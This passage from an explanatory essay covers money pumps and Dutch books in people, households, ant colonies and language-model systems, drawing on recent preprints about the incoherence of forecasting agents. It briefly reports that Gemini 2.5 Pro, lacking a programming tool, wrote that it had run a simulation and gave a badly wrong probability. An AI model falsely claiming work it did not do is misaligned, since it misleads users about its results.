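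*Multitasking Multi Armed Bandits and the Italian Judiciary* (2016) describes an attempt to stop judges from working on so many cases at once by having a group of them give priority to their oldest cases. By the end of the study, these judges had 87 fewer open cases than the comparison group. Their cases took 111 days less, a 12% reduction from the roughly 925 days they would otherwise have taken. Parties also appealed against their rulings 3.8% less often, so the judges don't seem to have become faster by being careless.

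The new rule changed the order of the cases as well as the number open, so the improvement can't all be credited to less switching between cases. Court records also measure delay, which includes time spent on other jobs as well as time lost to switching, as with Ruth's bicycle. Much of the loss falls on the people waiting for a verdict, who have no say in how the judge organises her work.

### Exploiting reversed preferences

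In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of bets like these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 35/36 chance of $4 | 1/36 chance of losing $1 | $3.86 |
| Risky | 11/36 chance of $16 | 25/36 chance of losing $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people preferred to play the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

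Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, explain how a trader could exploit a person's inconsistent preferences. Suppose a woman with $2 would choose a safe ticket over a risky one, but says she would accept no less than $3 for the safe ticket and $5 for the risky one.

| Trade | Her money afterwards | Her ticket |
|---|---|---|
| She buys the risky ticket for $5 | −$3 | Risky |
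| She swaps it for the safe ticket | −$3 | Safe |
| She sells the safe ticket for $3 | $0 | None |

She has lost her $2 for certain. But the first trade assumes that she would buy the risky ticket at the lowest price she would sell it for, and people often ask more for something than they would pay for it. This problem doesn't arise if she already owns the risky ticket. She then swaps it for the safe one and sells that for $3, although she wouldn't have sold the risky ticket for less than $5.

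Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, tested what happens when people actually make such trades. According to Arkes and colleagues, the number of reversals fell from 39 to 5 after the experimenters had exploited participants at most twice. In a group with no limit on the number of trades, reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three trades.

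Other experimenters found similar effects. In a 2003 experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, the rate of preference reversals began at 33%, halved after three rounds of exploitation and was below 5% after nine. In a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren, only 2 of 54 participants still reversed their preferences after three rounds. In 1985, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien had found that exploitation cut the average cost of a reversal by 39% but didn't make reversals rarer, though they were already uncommon.

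These experiments measure sure losses directly. They show that a trader can take money from people with inconsistent preferences, but also that most people soon stop losing it. It is less clear whether the participants worked out what the tickets were worth to them or merely noticed that this trader's offers were bad.

Experiments in which no trader exploits people's reversals give mixed results on whether experience reduces them. Cox and Grether found that reversals became much rarer over five rounds of an auction. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found no decline over six rounds of choices for real money. In an experiment by Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, market experience eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common, in which people choose the risky bet but put a higher price on the safe one.

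### What a trader could have taken from shoppers

Shopping records can also reveal inconsistent choices. Suppose Ruth buys bread and milk in two weeks with different prices:

| | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a loaf | $3 | $2 |
| Price of a carton of milk | $2 | $3 |
| What Ruth buys | 4 loaves, 2 cartons | 2 loaves, 4 cartons |
| What she pays | $16 | $16 |
| Cost of the other week's basket | $14 | $14 |

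In the first week, Ruth chose the bread-heavy basket when she could have had the milk-heavy one for less. In the second week, she chose the milk-heavy basket when the bread-heavy one was cheaper. If she prefers keeping leftover money to wasting it, no fixed ranking of the baskets can explain both choices. Her choices violate what economists call the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which rules out such cycles among any number of baskets.

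Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure how serious a violation is by what a trader could have earned from it. He would buy each basket at the prices of the week when Ruth didn't want it, then sell it to her at the prices of the week when she did. He would pay $14 for each basket and receive $16, so he would make $4. If p and x are the first week's prices and basket, and p′ and x′ are the second week's, then

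money pump index = [p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x)] / (p·x + p′·x′)

Here p·x is the cost of the first basket at the first week's prices. The top of the fraction is the trader's $4 and the bottom is the $32 Ruth spent, so the index is 12.5%. For a longer circle, the trader adds up the difference at each step in the same way.

An older measure, Afriat's efficiency index, is based on the share of each budget we would have to ignore to remove the contradiction. For Ruth, that share is also 12.5%. But suppose the other basket had cost $15.99 in the first week. Ignoring about a cent of that week's budget would then remove the contradiction, so it would be trivial by Afriat's measure. The trader could still make $2.01, or 6.3% of her spending.

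Echenique and colleagues applied their index to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city. The records covered 14 kinds of food over two years from June 1991. Of these households, 396 (80%) violated the axiom, but most violations were small. The index was typically about 6% of food spending, or roughly $12.80 of the average monthly bill of $213. Violations were more severe among households that were poorer, older, less educated or smaller.

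Some of the violations may come from errors in the data, since the price on a shelf isn't always the price a shopper pays. Echenique and colleagues tested whether such errors could explain indexes of this size and couldn't rule it out. This isn't strong evidence that the households were consistent, because the test compares the index with an upper limit on what errors could produce and so tends to miss real inconsistency. The test also assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household on each occasion, which may be wrong for someone who shops just before payday one month and just after it the next.

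The index is also hard to calculate. The purchases fall into 26 periods, which can form more than 10²⁵ different circles. In a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that a household's mean and median index are computationally hard to find in large datasets.

Despite its name, the index doesn't record a sure loss to a trader. Echenique and colleagues call their trader fictional, and Ruth paid the shop's normal prices. She may have missed a saving, because buying the milk-heavy basket first and the bread-heavy one second would have got her the same six loaves and six cartons for $28 instead of $32. But if she bought extra bread in the first week because she had guests, the cheaper order would have suited her less, and she missed nothing.

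*Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) argues that the amount of money a trader could extract from someone is a useful measure of how far that person departs from maximizing utility. It distinguishes two kinds of money pump, each corresponding to a different definition of utility maximization. We therefore have to decide what kind of utility function we expect a shopper to have before we can say how irrational she is.

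### Do inconsistent people fare worse?

Arkes and colleagues searched the literature for evidence that people lose anything by lacking "coherence", their term for consistency in beliefs, preferences and reasoning. In 107 articles on money pumps, they found no one repeatedly exploiting a person with circular preferences. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, only the four studies of exploitation described above tested whether people lost anything through reversals. They also found 200 publications on the rule that adding a third option shouldn't reverse a choice between the first two, and none showed that anyone had lost anything by breaking it.

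They also asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for cases in which inconsistency had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought only one was worth examining further. In it, people placed hypothetical bets as if two things were more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman had earlier found a similar pattern with real payoffs. Someone who chooses to bet on rain and wind instead of on rain, for the same prize, misses out on the prize whenever it rains without wind. But neither study tested whether people would keep making the mistake if a trader exploited it.

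Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for losses doesn't show that there are none. Researchers may have thought the losses were too obvious to test for, or may have tested for them, found nothing and been unable to publish. The four studies are therefore more informative than the other thousand or so articles.

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. They checked whether each person's estimates were consistent with each other under Bayes' rule and whether they matched the medical evidence. Arkes and colleagues report that the correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and that the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. This is a good reason not to treat consistency as a sign of knowledge. It is weaker evidence about Dutch books, because the men's beliefs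 didn't explain whether they had taken the test, and inconsistent beliefs can't lose people anything unless they act on them.

Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010), in *Inconsistency Pays?*, reported that participants who were inconsistent over time or violated expected-utility theory had substantially higher expected earnings than those who were consistent. The 881 participants made 40 choices between earlier and later payments and 32 choices between gambles. Most were inconsistent over time, and most violated expected-utility theory.

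*Beware Consistency*, a blog post about the study, quotes Berg and colleagues' explanation that most of the consistent participants were consistently impatient or consistently unwilling to take risks. Suppose people choose ten times between $50 today and $60 in a month. Someone who always takes the money today gets $500, someone who always waits gets $600, and someone who decides by tossing a coin gets $550 on average. If eight in ten consistent people are impatient, the consistent group averages $520, less than the coin-tossers' $550.

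Berg and colleagues measured earnings in dollars, so a lower total needn't mean a missed gain for the impatient participants, who wanted money sooner and got it. Inconsistent participants still earned more after Berg and colleagues controlled for socio-economic differences and the total risk each participant took, so greater risk-taking doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. The finding counts against the idea that consistent people generally earn more. It doesn't show that a patient person would gain by becoming inconsistent, or that a trader couldn't exploit the people who earned most.

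Some inconsistent-looking choices are also the best ones available. Arkes and colleagues describe a model by Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) of an animal trying to survive the winter. It can store up to 40 units of energy, uses one in each period, and starves if it has none left. It may feed in one of three places:

| Place | Chance of finding 2 units | Chance that a predator kills it |
|---|---|---|
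| A | 50% | 0 |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

When its reserves are between 15 and 38, the animal does best to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. This is probably because it will face the same two places again. If C is available, it can stay safely at A and move to C when its reserves run low. B restores only a tenth of a unit of energy per period on average, compared with half a unit at C, so an animal that has only B to fall back on must start using it sooner. Having A with C to fall back on is therefore a different option from having A with only B, so the animal's preferences aren't really circular, just as the traveller's weren't when they depended on where he had come from.

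Becoming consistent can take a lot of time too. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances. To compare every pair of these 3,000 beliefs, she would have to make 4,498,500 checks. At one second a check, this would take about 156 eight-hour days, not the more than six years of working days they report. Few people would spend that long to guard against a trader they may never meet. Checking pairs would also miss inconsistencies that involve three beliefs together, like the one in Ruth's football bets.

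### How a loss could escape notice

A trader who discovers that Ruth and Tom disagree about the weather can profit only until rivals find out. If he sells to Ruth at $65 and buys from Tom at $45, a second trader can sell at $60 and buy at $50 and still make $10. If more traders join in, the two prices should converge and the household's sure loss should disappear, even though Ruth and Tom still disagree.

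In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove that consumers whose preferences change over time never make a series of trades that leaves them strictly worse off when a competitive economy is in equilibrium. The result holds for any beliefs consumers have about their own future behaviour and for any time-separable preferences, meaning that what they consume in one period doesn't affect how much they value consumption in another. Laibson and Yariv note that a monopolist could exploit the same people.

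Suppose that on Monday Ruth wants to lock away $1,000 until Christmas, and on Tuesday she wants it back. If there is only one bank, it can charge her $10 each time, leaving her $20 poorer with nothing locked away. If several banks compete and the paperwork costs them nothing, they will undercut one another until both fees reach zero.

The protection is weaker when trading is costly. If the paperwork costs a bank $1 each time, Ruth loses $2 however many banks there are. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) conclude that with transaction costs, Dutch books are plausible only when people misjudge their own future behaviour. As in the case of the leaking pipe, Ruth loses money because she doesn't foresee her own choices. If she knew on Monday that she would change her mind on Tuesday, she wouldn't pay to lock the money away.

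This result makes the failure to find money pumps harder to interpret. We would expect few victims in a competitive market whether or not people are consistent, so the places to look are those without competition. For example, only the academic's dean can offer her a different post in his department.

Competition between traders also does little to reduce the other two losses. No trader profited when Ruth and Tom ate mushroom pizza, so rivals had no profit to compete away. Rivals wouldn't save the household any time at the workbench either.

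A loss may also be too small to detect. Suppose inconsistency costs people 1% of their income, or $500 a year for someone earning $50,000. If the standard deviation of incomes is half the average, a study would need about 39,000 consistent people and as many inconsistent ones to have an 80% chance of finding the difference by the usual statistical standards. None of the studies above is nearly large enough to rule out a loss of this size.

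### Inconsistent ants and consistent colonies

Ruth, Tom and Meg each ranked the holidays consistently, but their majority preferences formed a cycle. Some social insects show the opposite pattern. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes honeybees that chose inconsistently among artificial flowers differing in length and nectar strength. It suggests that a colony can choose well even when its workers do not.

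Edwards and Pratt (2009) tested this with decoys in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*. A decoy is an extra option that is clearly worse than one of the original two but not clearly worse than the other. Suppose ants like dark nests with narrow entrances, and must choose between a darker nest and one with a narrower entrance. A third nest that is as dark as the first but has an even wider entrance is a decoy. It shouldn't affect the choice between the original two, but in many animals a decoy makes the option it resembles more attractive.

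According to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, Edwards and Pratt tested 26 ant colonies. The colonies divided roughly evenly between the original two nests, and adding a decoy made no difference. A later study, *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011), compared colonies with lone ants and found that only the lone ants were susceptible to the decoy.

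Pratt's explanation is that an ant in a colony typically visits only one nest, so it can't compare nests. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a simple model in which each ant either rejects a nest and keeps searching, or accepts it and recruits others. The model is enough to reproduce how colonies choose.

In such a model, a decoy does not change the ratio of support between the original two nests. Suppose 60 scouts divide equally between two nests, and 60% of visitors accept the first and 50% accept the second. The nests gain 18 and 15 supporters, a ratio of 6 to 5. If a decoy attracts a third of the scouts, the original nests gain 12 and 10, which is the same ratio. A lone ant that visited all three nests, however, could compare the decoy with the nest it resembles and rate that nest more highly as a result.

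Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, found that colonies chose no better than lone ants when the nests were easy to tell apart. The comparison may also be unfair to the lone ants, since ants don't normally choose a nest in isolation, as Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) caution in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*.

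The decoy experiments show that a group's choices can be more consistent than its members' choices when each member judges only what it has seen. They don't measure any of the three losses, because they test whether an ant's choice changes but not whether the change harms it. The colonies chose the original two nests about equally often, so a lone ant that a decoy swayed towards one of them may have ended up with an equally good home.

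### What laboratory stakes and field records leave uncertain

Experimenters know exactly which options their participants had, and they can supply a trader. But the sums are small and participants get feedback quickly. Chu and Chu's participants met the same trick again almost at once, whereas someone who chooses a pension badly may not find out for 30 years. Larger stakes might make people more careful, and many researchers have found fewer preference reversals with real rewards than with imaginary ones. But reversals still occur with real money, and we can't tell from experiments with a few dollars what people would do with their savings.

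Court and grocery records cover real trials and household budgets, but they leave out much of what people were trying to do. A judge may interrupt one case because she is waiting for a witness in another. A shopper may switch brands because her son has come home from college. Researchers also have to group products, and a household that chose consistently among brands of coffee can seem inconsistent when all coffee counts as one product. Purchase records rarely include offers that people turned down, so they can't show how often someone recognized a bad series of trades and refused it.

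## Measurements on language models and agents built from several components

An ant colony can choose consistently even though each ant judges only the nest it has visited. Software that divides a question among several language models (programs trained to predict text) may produce inconsistent answers even when each model answers its own part sensibly.

### Four specialists and one question

Kotawala (2026) tested the betting argument on systems like this in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*. The paper is a preprint, though three workshops at a 2026 machine-learning conference accepted earlier versions.

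In one test, a system had to forecast which kind of American AI startup would have the largest stock-market launch of 2026. Its planning program gave each of four specialists one sector: infrastructure, AI models, applications or anything else. No specialist saw the other three. Exactly one sector had to win, so the four probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 2.50. If the system bought bets at those probabilities, a trader could sell it a ticket on every sector, each worth $1 if that sector won, for $2.50 in total and pay back only $1.

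Kotawala measures incoherence by the straight-line distance from the list of answers to the nearest coherent list. These answers are 1.50 too high in total, so the nearest coherent list is 0.375 lower on each of the four:

distance = √(4 × 0.375²) = (2.50 − 1)/2 = 0.75

For m possible outcomes, we divide the excess by √m, as long as the subtraction doesn't make any probability negative. The earlier measure for Ruth and Tom used only the largest gap on any one claim, which would be 0.375 here.

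Each specialist was coherent on its own, since it gave a single probability between 0 and 1. Kotawala proves that when only one component answers each question, coherent components guarantee a coherent whole if and only if no constraint links their questions. A specialist in Spanish football and a specialist in Norwegian weather, for example, can't contradict each other, because any coherent answer from one is compatible with any coherent answer from the other. When a constraint does link the questions, components can give answers that are coherent separately but violate the constraint together.

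The size of the incoherence depends on how much the components disagree. Suppose the household picks Ruth or Tom at random to give a credence in rain, then picks again for a credence in a dry day.

| Credence in rain | Credence in a dry day | Total | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, 0.7 | Ruth, 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ruth, 0.7 | Tom, 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.045 |
| Tom, 0.4 | Ruth, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.045 |
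| Tom, 0.4 | Tom, 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |

The average squared distance is 0.0225. This is also the variance of their credences in rain, since each of them is 0.15 away from their average of 0.55. If exactly one of several outcomes will happen, each component's own list is coherent and the assignment is random, then

expected squared distance = variance of the components' answers, averaged over the outcomes

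Kotawala derived similar formulas for other kinds of link and tested them on 469 groups of linked forecasting questions. With four random assignments per group, this gave 1,876 combined answers. The components were four fairly small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B. Kotawala first adjusted each model's own answers to make them coherent, so any remaining incoherence came from combining them.

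| Link between the questions | Incoherent combined answers |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes will happen | 94% |
| One claim denies the other | 66% |
| One claim is "A or B" | 43% |
| One claim is "A and B" | 33% |

The first two kinds of link require an exact total, which is hard to hit. The other two allow a range. If A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.7, for example, "A and B" can have any probability from 0.3 to 0.6. The formulas predicted the average squared distance to within 7% for three of the four kinds, but for "A and B" the observed value was 17% below the prediction.

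Using different models made the incoherence worse but wasn't its only cause. When all four components were separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, between 22% and 60% of the average distance remained, depending on the kind of link. A panel of stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, was still incoherent on 98% of the questions with exactly one winning outcome, although its average distance was 0.072 instead of 0.118.

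Most of these tests assigned questions at random, which a working system would be unlikely to do. When a planner chose the specialists for 20 questions, the average distance was 0.113, about half that under random assignment, but all 20 combined answers were incoherent.

### What the incoherence would cost a bettor

Kotawala also calculated how much a bettor would have lost by relying on the combined answers in 1,770 bets with known results. The bettor divides a fixed stake among the claims in proportion to their probabilities. The bettor's score, measured in nats, is the natural logarithm of the share placed on the claim that came true. Making the probabilities coherent before betting raised the score by an average of 0.115 nats per bet. Since e^0.115 is about 1.12, the bettor would typically have had about 12% more money on the winning claim.

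That average counts 518 bets as zero because they didn't have exactly one true claim. On the other 1,252 bets, the gain was 0.168 nats, or about 18%. For bettors whose rules already made the probabilities coherent, the gain on the same 1,252 bets was 0.006 nats, or 0.6%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

None of this was a sure loss, because no trader bought or sold anything. When exactly one outcome will happen, the bettor isn't even relying on incoherent probabilities, since dividing its stake in proportion rescales them to add up to 1. The calculation then compares two ways of correcting the same answers. Suppose the four specialists had given these probabilities:

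| Sector | Answer | Divided by 2.50 | Reduced by 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.525 |
| AI models | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.225 |
| Applications | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Anything else | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.125 |

Subtraction leads the bettor to back the favourite more heavily than division does. This leaves the bettor 0.38 nats better off if infrastructure wins and 0.47 nats worse off if "anything else" does. In Kotawala's data, the overall effect was concentrated in 162 bets of this kind, on which subtraction did better by 0.60 nats per bet. With the stronger models, the estimated gain was 0.107 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.12 to a gain of 0.36. The evidence that combined answers are incoherent is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this costs a sensible bettor money.

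### Getting a coherent answer, and what it takes

Projection, which moves the answers to the nearest coherent list, removes the incoherence. It also makes the answers more accurate as long as the results obey the link. In the example above, the total squared error falls by 0.75², or 0.5625, whichever sector wins. Ruth and Tom's combined penalty fell for the same reason when they both moved to 0.55.

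Projection takes about a millisecond and needs no further answers from the models, but someone has to specify how the questions are linked. Kotawala supplied the links for projection, whereas the competing remedies had to work from ordinary language. If components exchange free-form messages, the links may not be written down anywhere.

The competing remedies helped less reliably. Giving each specialist web search results raised the average distance from 0.260 to 0.283. Prompts that described all the outcomes lowered it to 0.066 but made 5 of 30 groups worse. Having another language model combine the answers lowered it from 0.214 to 0.028, though 7 of 100 groups got worse. In a separate test on 20 questions, Kotawala showed each specialist the other outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1, and the other specialists' answers. The average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298,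 but every combined answer was still incoherent.

Letting a planner consult the specialists repeatedly worked better, at the price of many more calls to the models. For a group of five linked questions and four specialists, the reported rates imply roughly these numbers:

| Method | Calls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist per question, then projection | 5 | Coherent |
| Every specialist answers every question, then averaging | 20 | Coherent |
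| A planner without reasoning consults specialists | 24 | Average distance below 0.01 |
| A planner with reasoning consults specialists | 34 | Coherent in all 200 trials |

Averaging works because an average of coherent lists is coherent. It needs four times as many calls as assigning each question to one specialist, and it loses much of the benefit of having specialists. It protects the system only from bets that are all offered at the same time, because averaging with fixed weights violates Conditionalization, as it did for the duellists.

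The extra calls are overhead from dividing the work, but they don't measure the effect of switching tasks. Kotawala didn't separate the calls that hand work over from the calls that answer questions, or compare a model that keeps to one task with one that alternates between two. The other experiments described below didn't do this either, so none of these studies measured in language models what Rogers and Monsell measured in people, who answered more slowly when they changed tasks.

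### Predictions about later predictions

A single model's current predictions can also be inconsistent with those it will make after learning more. In the preprint *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) compare a model's current prediction with the average of its possible later ones. They draw imaginary data sets from the model's own predictions, update the model on each set and average the resulting predictions. The averaged form of Reflection requires this average to match the current prediction. The comparison needs no real outcomes because it tests only whether the model's predictions are consistent with each other.

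Let D be the total variation distance between the two predictions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose that on Monday Ruth's credence in rain on Wednesday is 0.6, but the average of the credences she might have on Tuesday is 0.5. D is then 0.1, and the trader can use a version of the Lewis–Teller method:

1. On Monday he sells her a $1 rain ticket for 60 cents.
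2. Also on Monday, he pays her 50 cents for a promise to give him, on Tuesday, whatever price she then considers fair for a rain ticket.
3. On Tuesday he buys a rain ticket from her at that price.

On Tuesday, the price he pays her equals the amount she owes him under the promise. On Wednesday, the two rain tickets cancel. She is left with the 10-cent loss from Monday, regardless of what she learned or whether it rained.

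Larger tickets would lose her more, so Reason and colleagues allow only bets that she could always pay, without counting the tickets she holds as cover. Suppose she starts with $1 and each ticket pays s dollars. After Monday's trades she has 1 − sD and may have to pay out s. The largest ticket she can afford therefore satisfies

1 − sD = s, so s = 1/(1 + D)

Her sure loss is sD, which gives

largest sure loss = D/(1 + D)

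When D is 0.1, this is about 9% of her wealth. Even when D is 1, she loses only half.

No other set of bets can guarantee a larger loss. The guaranteed loss, L, can't exceed D times the difference between the best and worst payouts of the weather tickets traded on Monday. If Ruth must always be able to pay, that difference can't exceed the 1 − L she will have left. So L is at most D(1 − L), which rearranges to the same limit.

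D is hard to estimate fairly from a sample of updates, so Reason and colleagues measured a related ratio. They divided the squared gap between the current prediction and the average later prediction by the variance of the later predictions. If Ruth's Tuesday credence is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, the ratio is 0.1²/0.2², or 0.25. They tested statistical and machine-learning predictors on tables of data but didn't test language models. Exact Bayesian methods had a ratio indistinguishable from zero. On the datasets with numerical targets, the median ratio was 0.47 for a method that predicts from the most similar past cases and 0.90 for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees.

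The most accurate predictors weren't always the most consistent. Versions of TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to predict from tables, made the best predictions on seven of eight datasets. But on all five datasets that involved sorting cases into categories, TabPFN's ratio was at least ten times that of an approximate Bayesian method that was usually less accurate.

To find out whether such mismatches affect decisions, Reason and colleagues used models to choose which data to collect next. Two standard formulas score each choice by how much uncertainty it should remove. Both subtract the uncertainty expected after the new data arrive, one from the uncertainty in the current prediction and the other from the uncertainty in the average later prediction. The scores are equal when these two predictions match. Otherwise, the uncertainty in the average later prediction can vary from one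 choice to another, and the formulas may lead to different data being collected.

In 1,000 simulated environments, the formulas disagreed on 26% to 80% of decisions for eight approximate models, depending on the model, and never disagreed for an exact Bayesian model. On average, all eight models did worse with the formula that starts from the current prediction. Models with a larger ratio didn't always lose more per disagreement. Two models with about the same ratio lost 0.030 and 0.0035 nats per disagreement. The loss depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were.

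This loss is a missed gain, because a model could have collected better data with the same beliefs. In a simpler test, a model that used the first formula chose worse data than random selection. With the second formula, it came within 0.008 nats of exact Bayesian inference. The model avoided most of the loss by changing how it decided, like the household that switches to voting together on its pizza trades.

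### Language models given new evidence

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), also a preprint, tested how language models revise their beliefs. In one task, a model had to identify an imaginary protein from the results of experiments. The model was given the initial probability of each protein and how likely each protein was to produce each result, so Bayes' rule determined the correct answer.

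In an example with four proteins, the correct probability for the most likely one was 0.967. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, gave it 0.643 when it had to answer immediately and 0.967 when it could reason first. In a harder version with no exact formula for the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro without a programming tool wrote that it had run a simulation and gave 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was about 0.26. With the tool, it wrote a working simulation and gave 0.266.

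Poor belief updating led to poor results when Filbry and colleagues compared five models with a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the true protein was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than the program's. Gemma 4 31B matched the program on the simpler version of the task when it used reasoning.

This task tests whether a model can apply Bayes' rule to probabilities supplied by someone else, not whether its own beliefs fit together over time. Filbry and colleagues came closer to testing the model's own beliefs with a game of Twenty Questions, in which they calculated the correct update from the model's own estimates of how well each animal would fit each answer. The models soon drifted away from that update without reasoning, but Gemma 4 31B with reasoning remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

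Reasoning also used much more computation than the protein task required. The models often kept checking an answer for thousands of words after getting it right. This extra computation would accumulate in an agent that has to update its beliefs at every step.

### One model in separate conversations

In the same preprint, Filbry and colleagues searched for Dutch books in the answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. They used 30 scenarios about future events, ten for each of three rules: a claim and its denial should have probabilities that add up to 1, a stricter condition shouldn't be more likely than a looser one, and two wordings of the same claim should have the same probability.

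In separate chats, Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. It gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026, and a 90% chance that it would close below $140. Almost every combination of model and probability rule had violations in more than half the scenarios. When all the questions were in one chat, Gemini broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma in one of 30.

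Separate chats are like components that have no access to one another's answers, so this agrees with Kotawala's result for separate runs of one model. In a single chat, a model that has just answered 35% only has to subtract that from 100% to get the probability of the denial.

The rates measure how often the answers broke a rule but not by how much. Gemini once gave 50% to a claim and 55% to its denial, and this 5-point excess counts as much as the 23-point excess in the Taiwan example. The models' answers were also partly random, and even small variation can break a rule that requires an exact total. Some of the paired wordings also aren't quite equivalent. In one pair, one question is whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots and the other is whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so a trader who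 treated these as one claim might lose money.

### Training a model against a trader

Learning to predict text may itself cause some of this inconsistency, according to a preprint by Dragonevskiy that has not been peer reviewed. Suppose 80% of the formal texts in a model's training data assert a claim and 80% of the casual texts deny it. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 when the question is formal and 0.2 when it is casual. A trader can then use a casual question to buy a ticket from the model for 20 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true, and a formal question to sell it back for 80 cents, making 60 cents whether or not the claim is true.

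The model is right about the texts, because a text's style is evidence of what its author will assert, but a user's style is no evidence about the claim. Dragonevskiy proves that more text or a larger model wouldn't remove the gap in such a case, because training never compares the answers to one question in two styles.

To see how exploitable real models are, Dragonevskiy measured the guaranteed loss per dollar staked for four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The plan was to abandon the project if every model's median loss within a single question format was below 5 cents. All four medians were below that threshold, and the highest was 2.4 cents.

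A later analysis of the data showed larger losses between question formats. When a trader could bet on both a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false version of it, the average loss was 15 cents for the smallest model and 6.4 cents for the largest. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but its median losses on questions comparing mountains or rivers were above 40 cents. These comparisons were made after the main result, so they are more useful for deciding where to look for the problem than for estimating how common it is.

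Dragonevskiy then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to minimize

error on factual questions + λ × the trader's guaranteed profit

where λ sets how much the profit matters. The trader always chose the best available bets on a claim and its denial, or on one claim in two formats. In the first trial, the median loss on a claim and its denial fell from 24 cents to 0.3 cents. But in half the runs the model achieved this without tracking the truth. It either gave every claim a probability near 0.5 or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another and not with the facts. Coherence alone allows both.

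A second version added a Brier penalty on claims whose truth was known. The table shows losses in cents per dollar staked, averaged over ten runs for the first and last columns:

| Bets | Factual training only | With the Brier penalty | With the Brier penalty and the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim and its denial (median) | 28.2 | 11.8 | 0.15 |
| One claim in two formats (mean) | 11.6 | 13.7 | 4.1 |

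The Brier penalty accounts for part of the improvement on denials, but only the trader reduced the losses between formats. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8% with both additions and 83.2% without them, so improving coherence didn't reduce accuracy. The method also halved the losses between formats on Phi-3.5 mini, a model from another family.

It was less dependable on a model with 7 billion parameters. The losses on denials disappeared, but those between formats fell by slightly less than the planned 50%, and one of four runs ended with 51% accuracy on the factual questions. Four further runs avoided this collapse by weakening the trader's influence or strengthening the Brier penalty, but four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved.

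Dragonevskiy also tried projection on the untrained smaller model. It raised accuracy from 53% to 61% for pairs of a claim and its denial, but lowered it from 50% to 47% for pairs of wordings. Projection guarantees a smaller squared error, but it can still move a probability to the wrong side of 0.5.

Both projection and the first trader needed someone to specify which claims belonged together. In another trial, a small network had to distinguish four real Dutch books from four decoys without being told which were real. By the end of training, it put 75% of its budget on the real ones, and the language model it traded against became about as hard to exploit as before. The decoys were simple, though, and nobody has tested such a trader on ordinary text.

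A low loss can also reflect overconfidence. Before any of this training, the 7-billion-parameter model was nearly certain about almost every claim, including many about imaginary people and objects. Giving every claim a probability near 0 or 1 makes many of the rules easy to satisfy, so part of that model's apparent coherence came from overconfidence.
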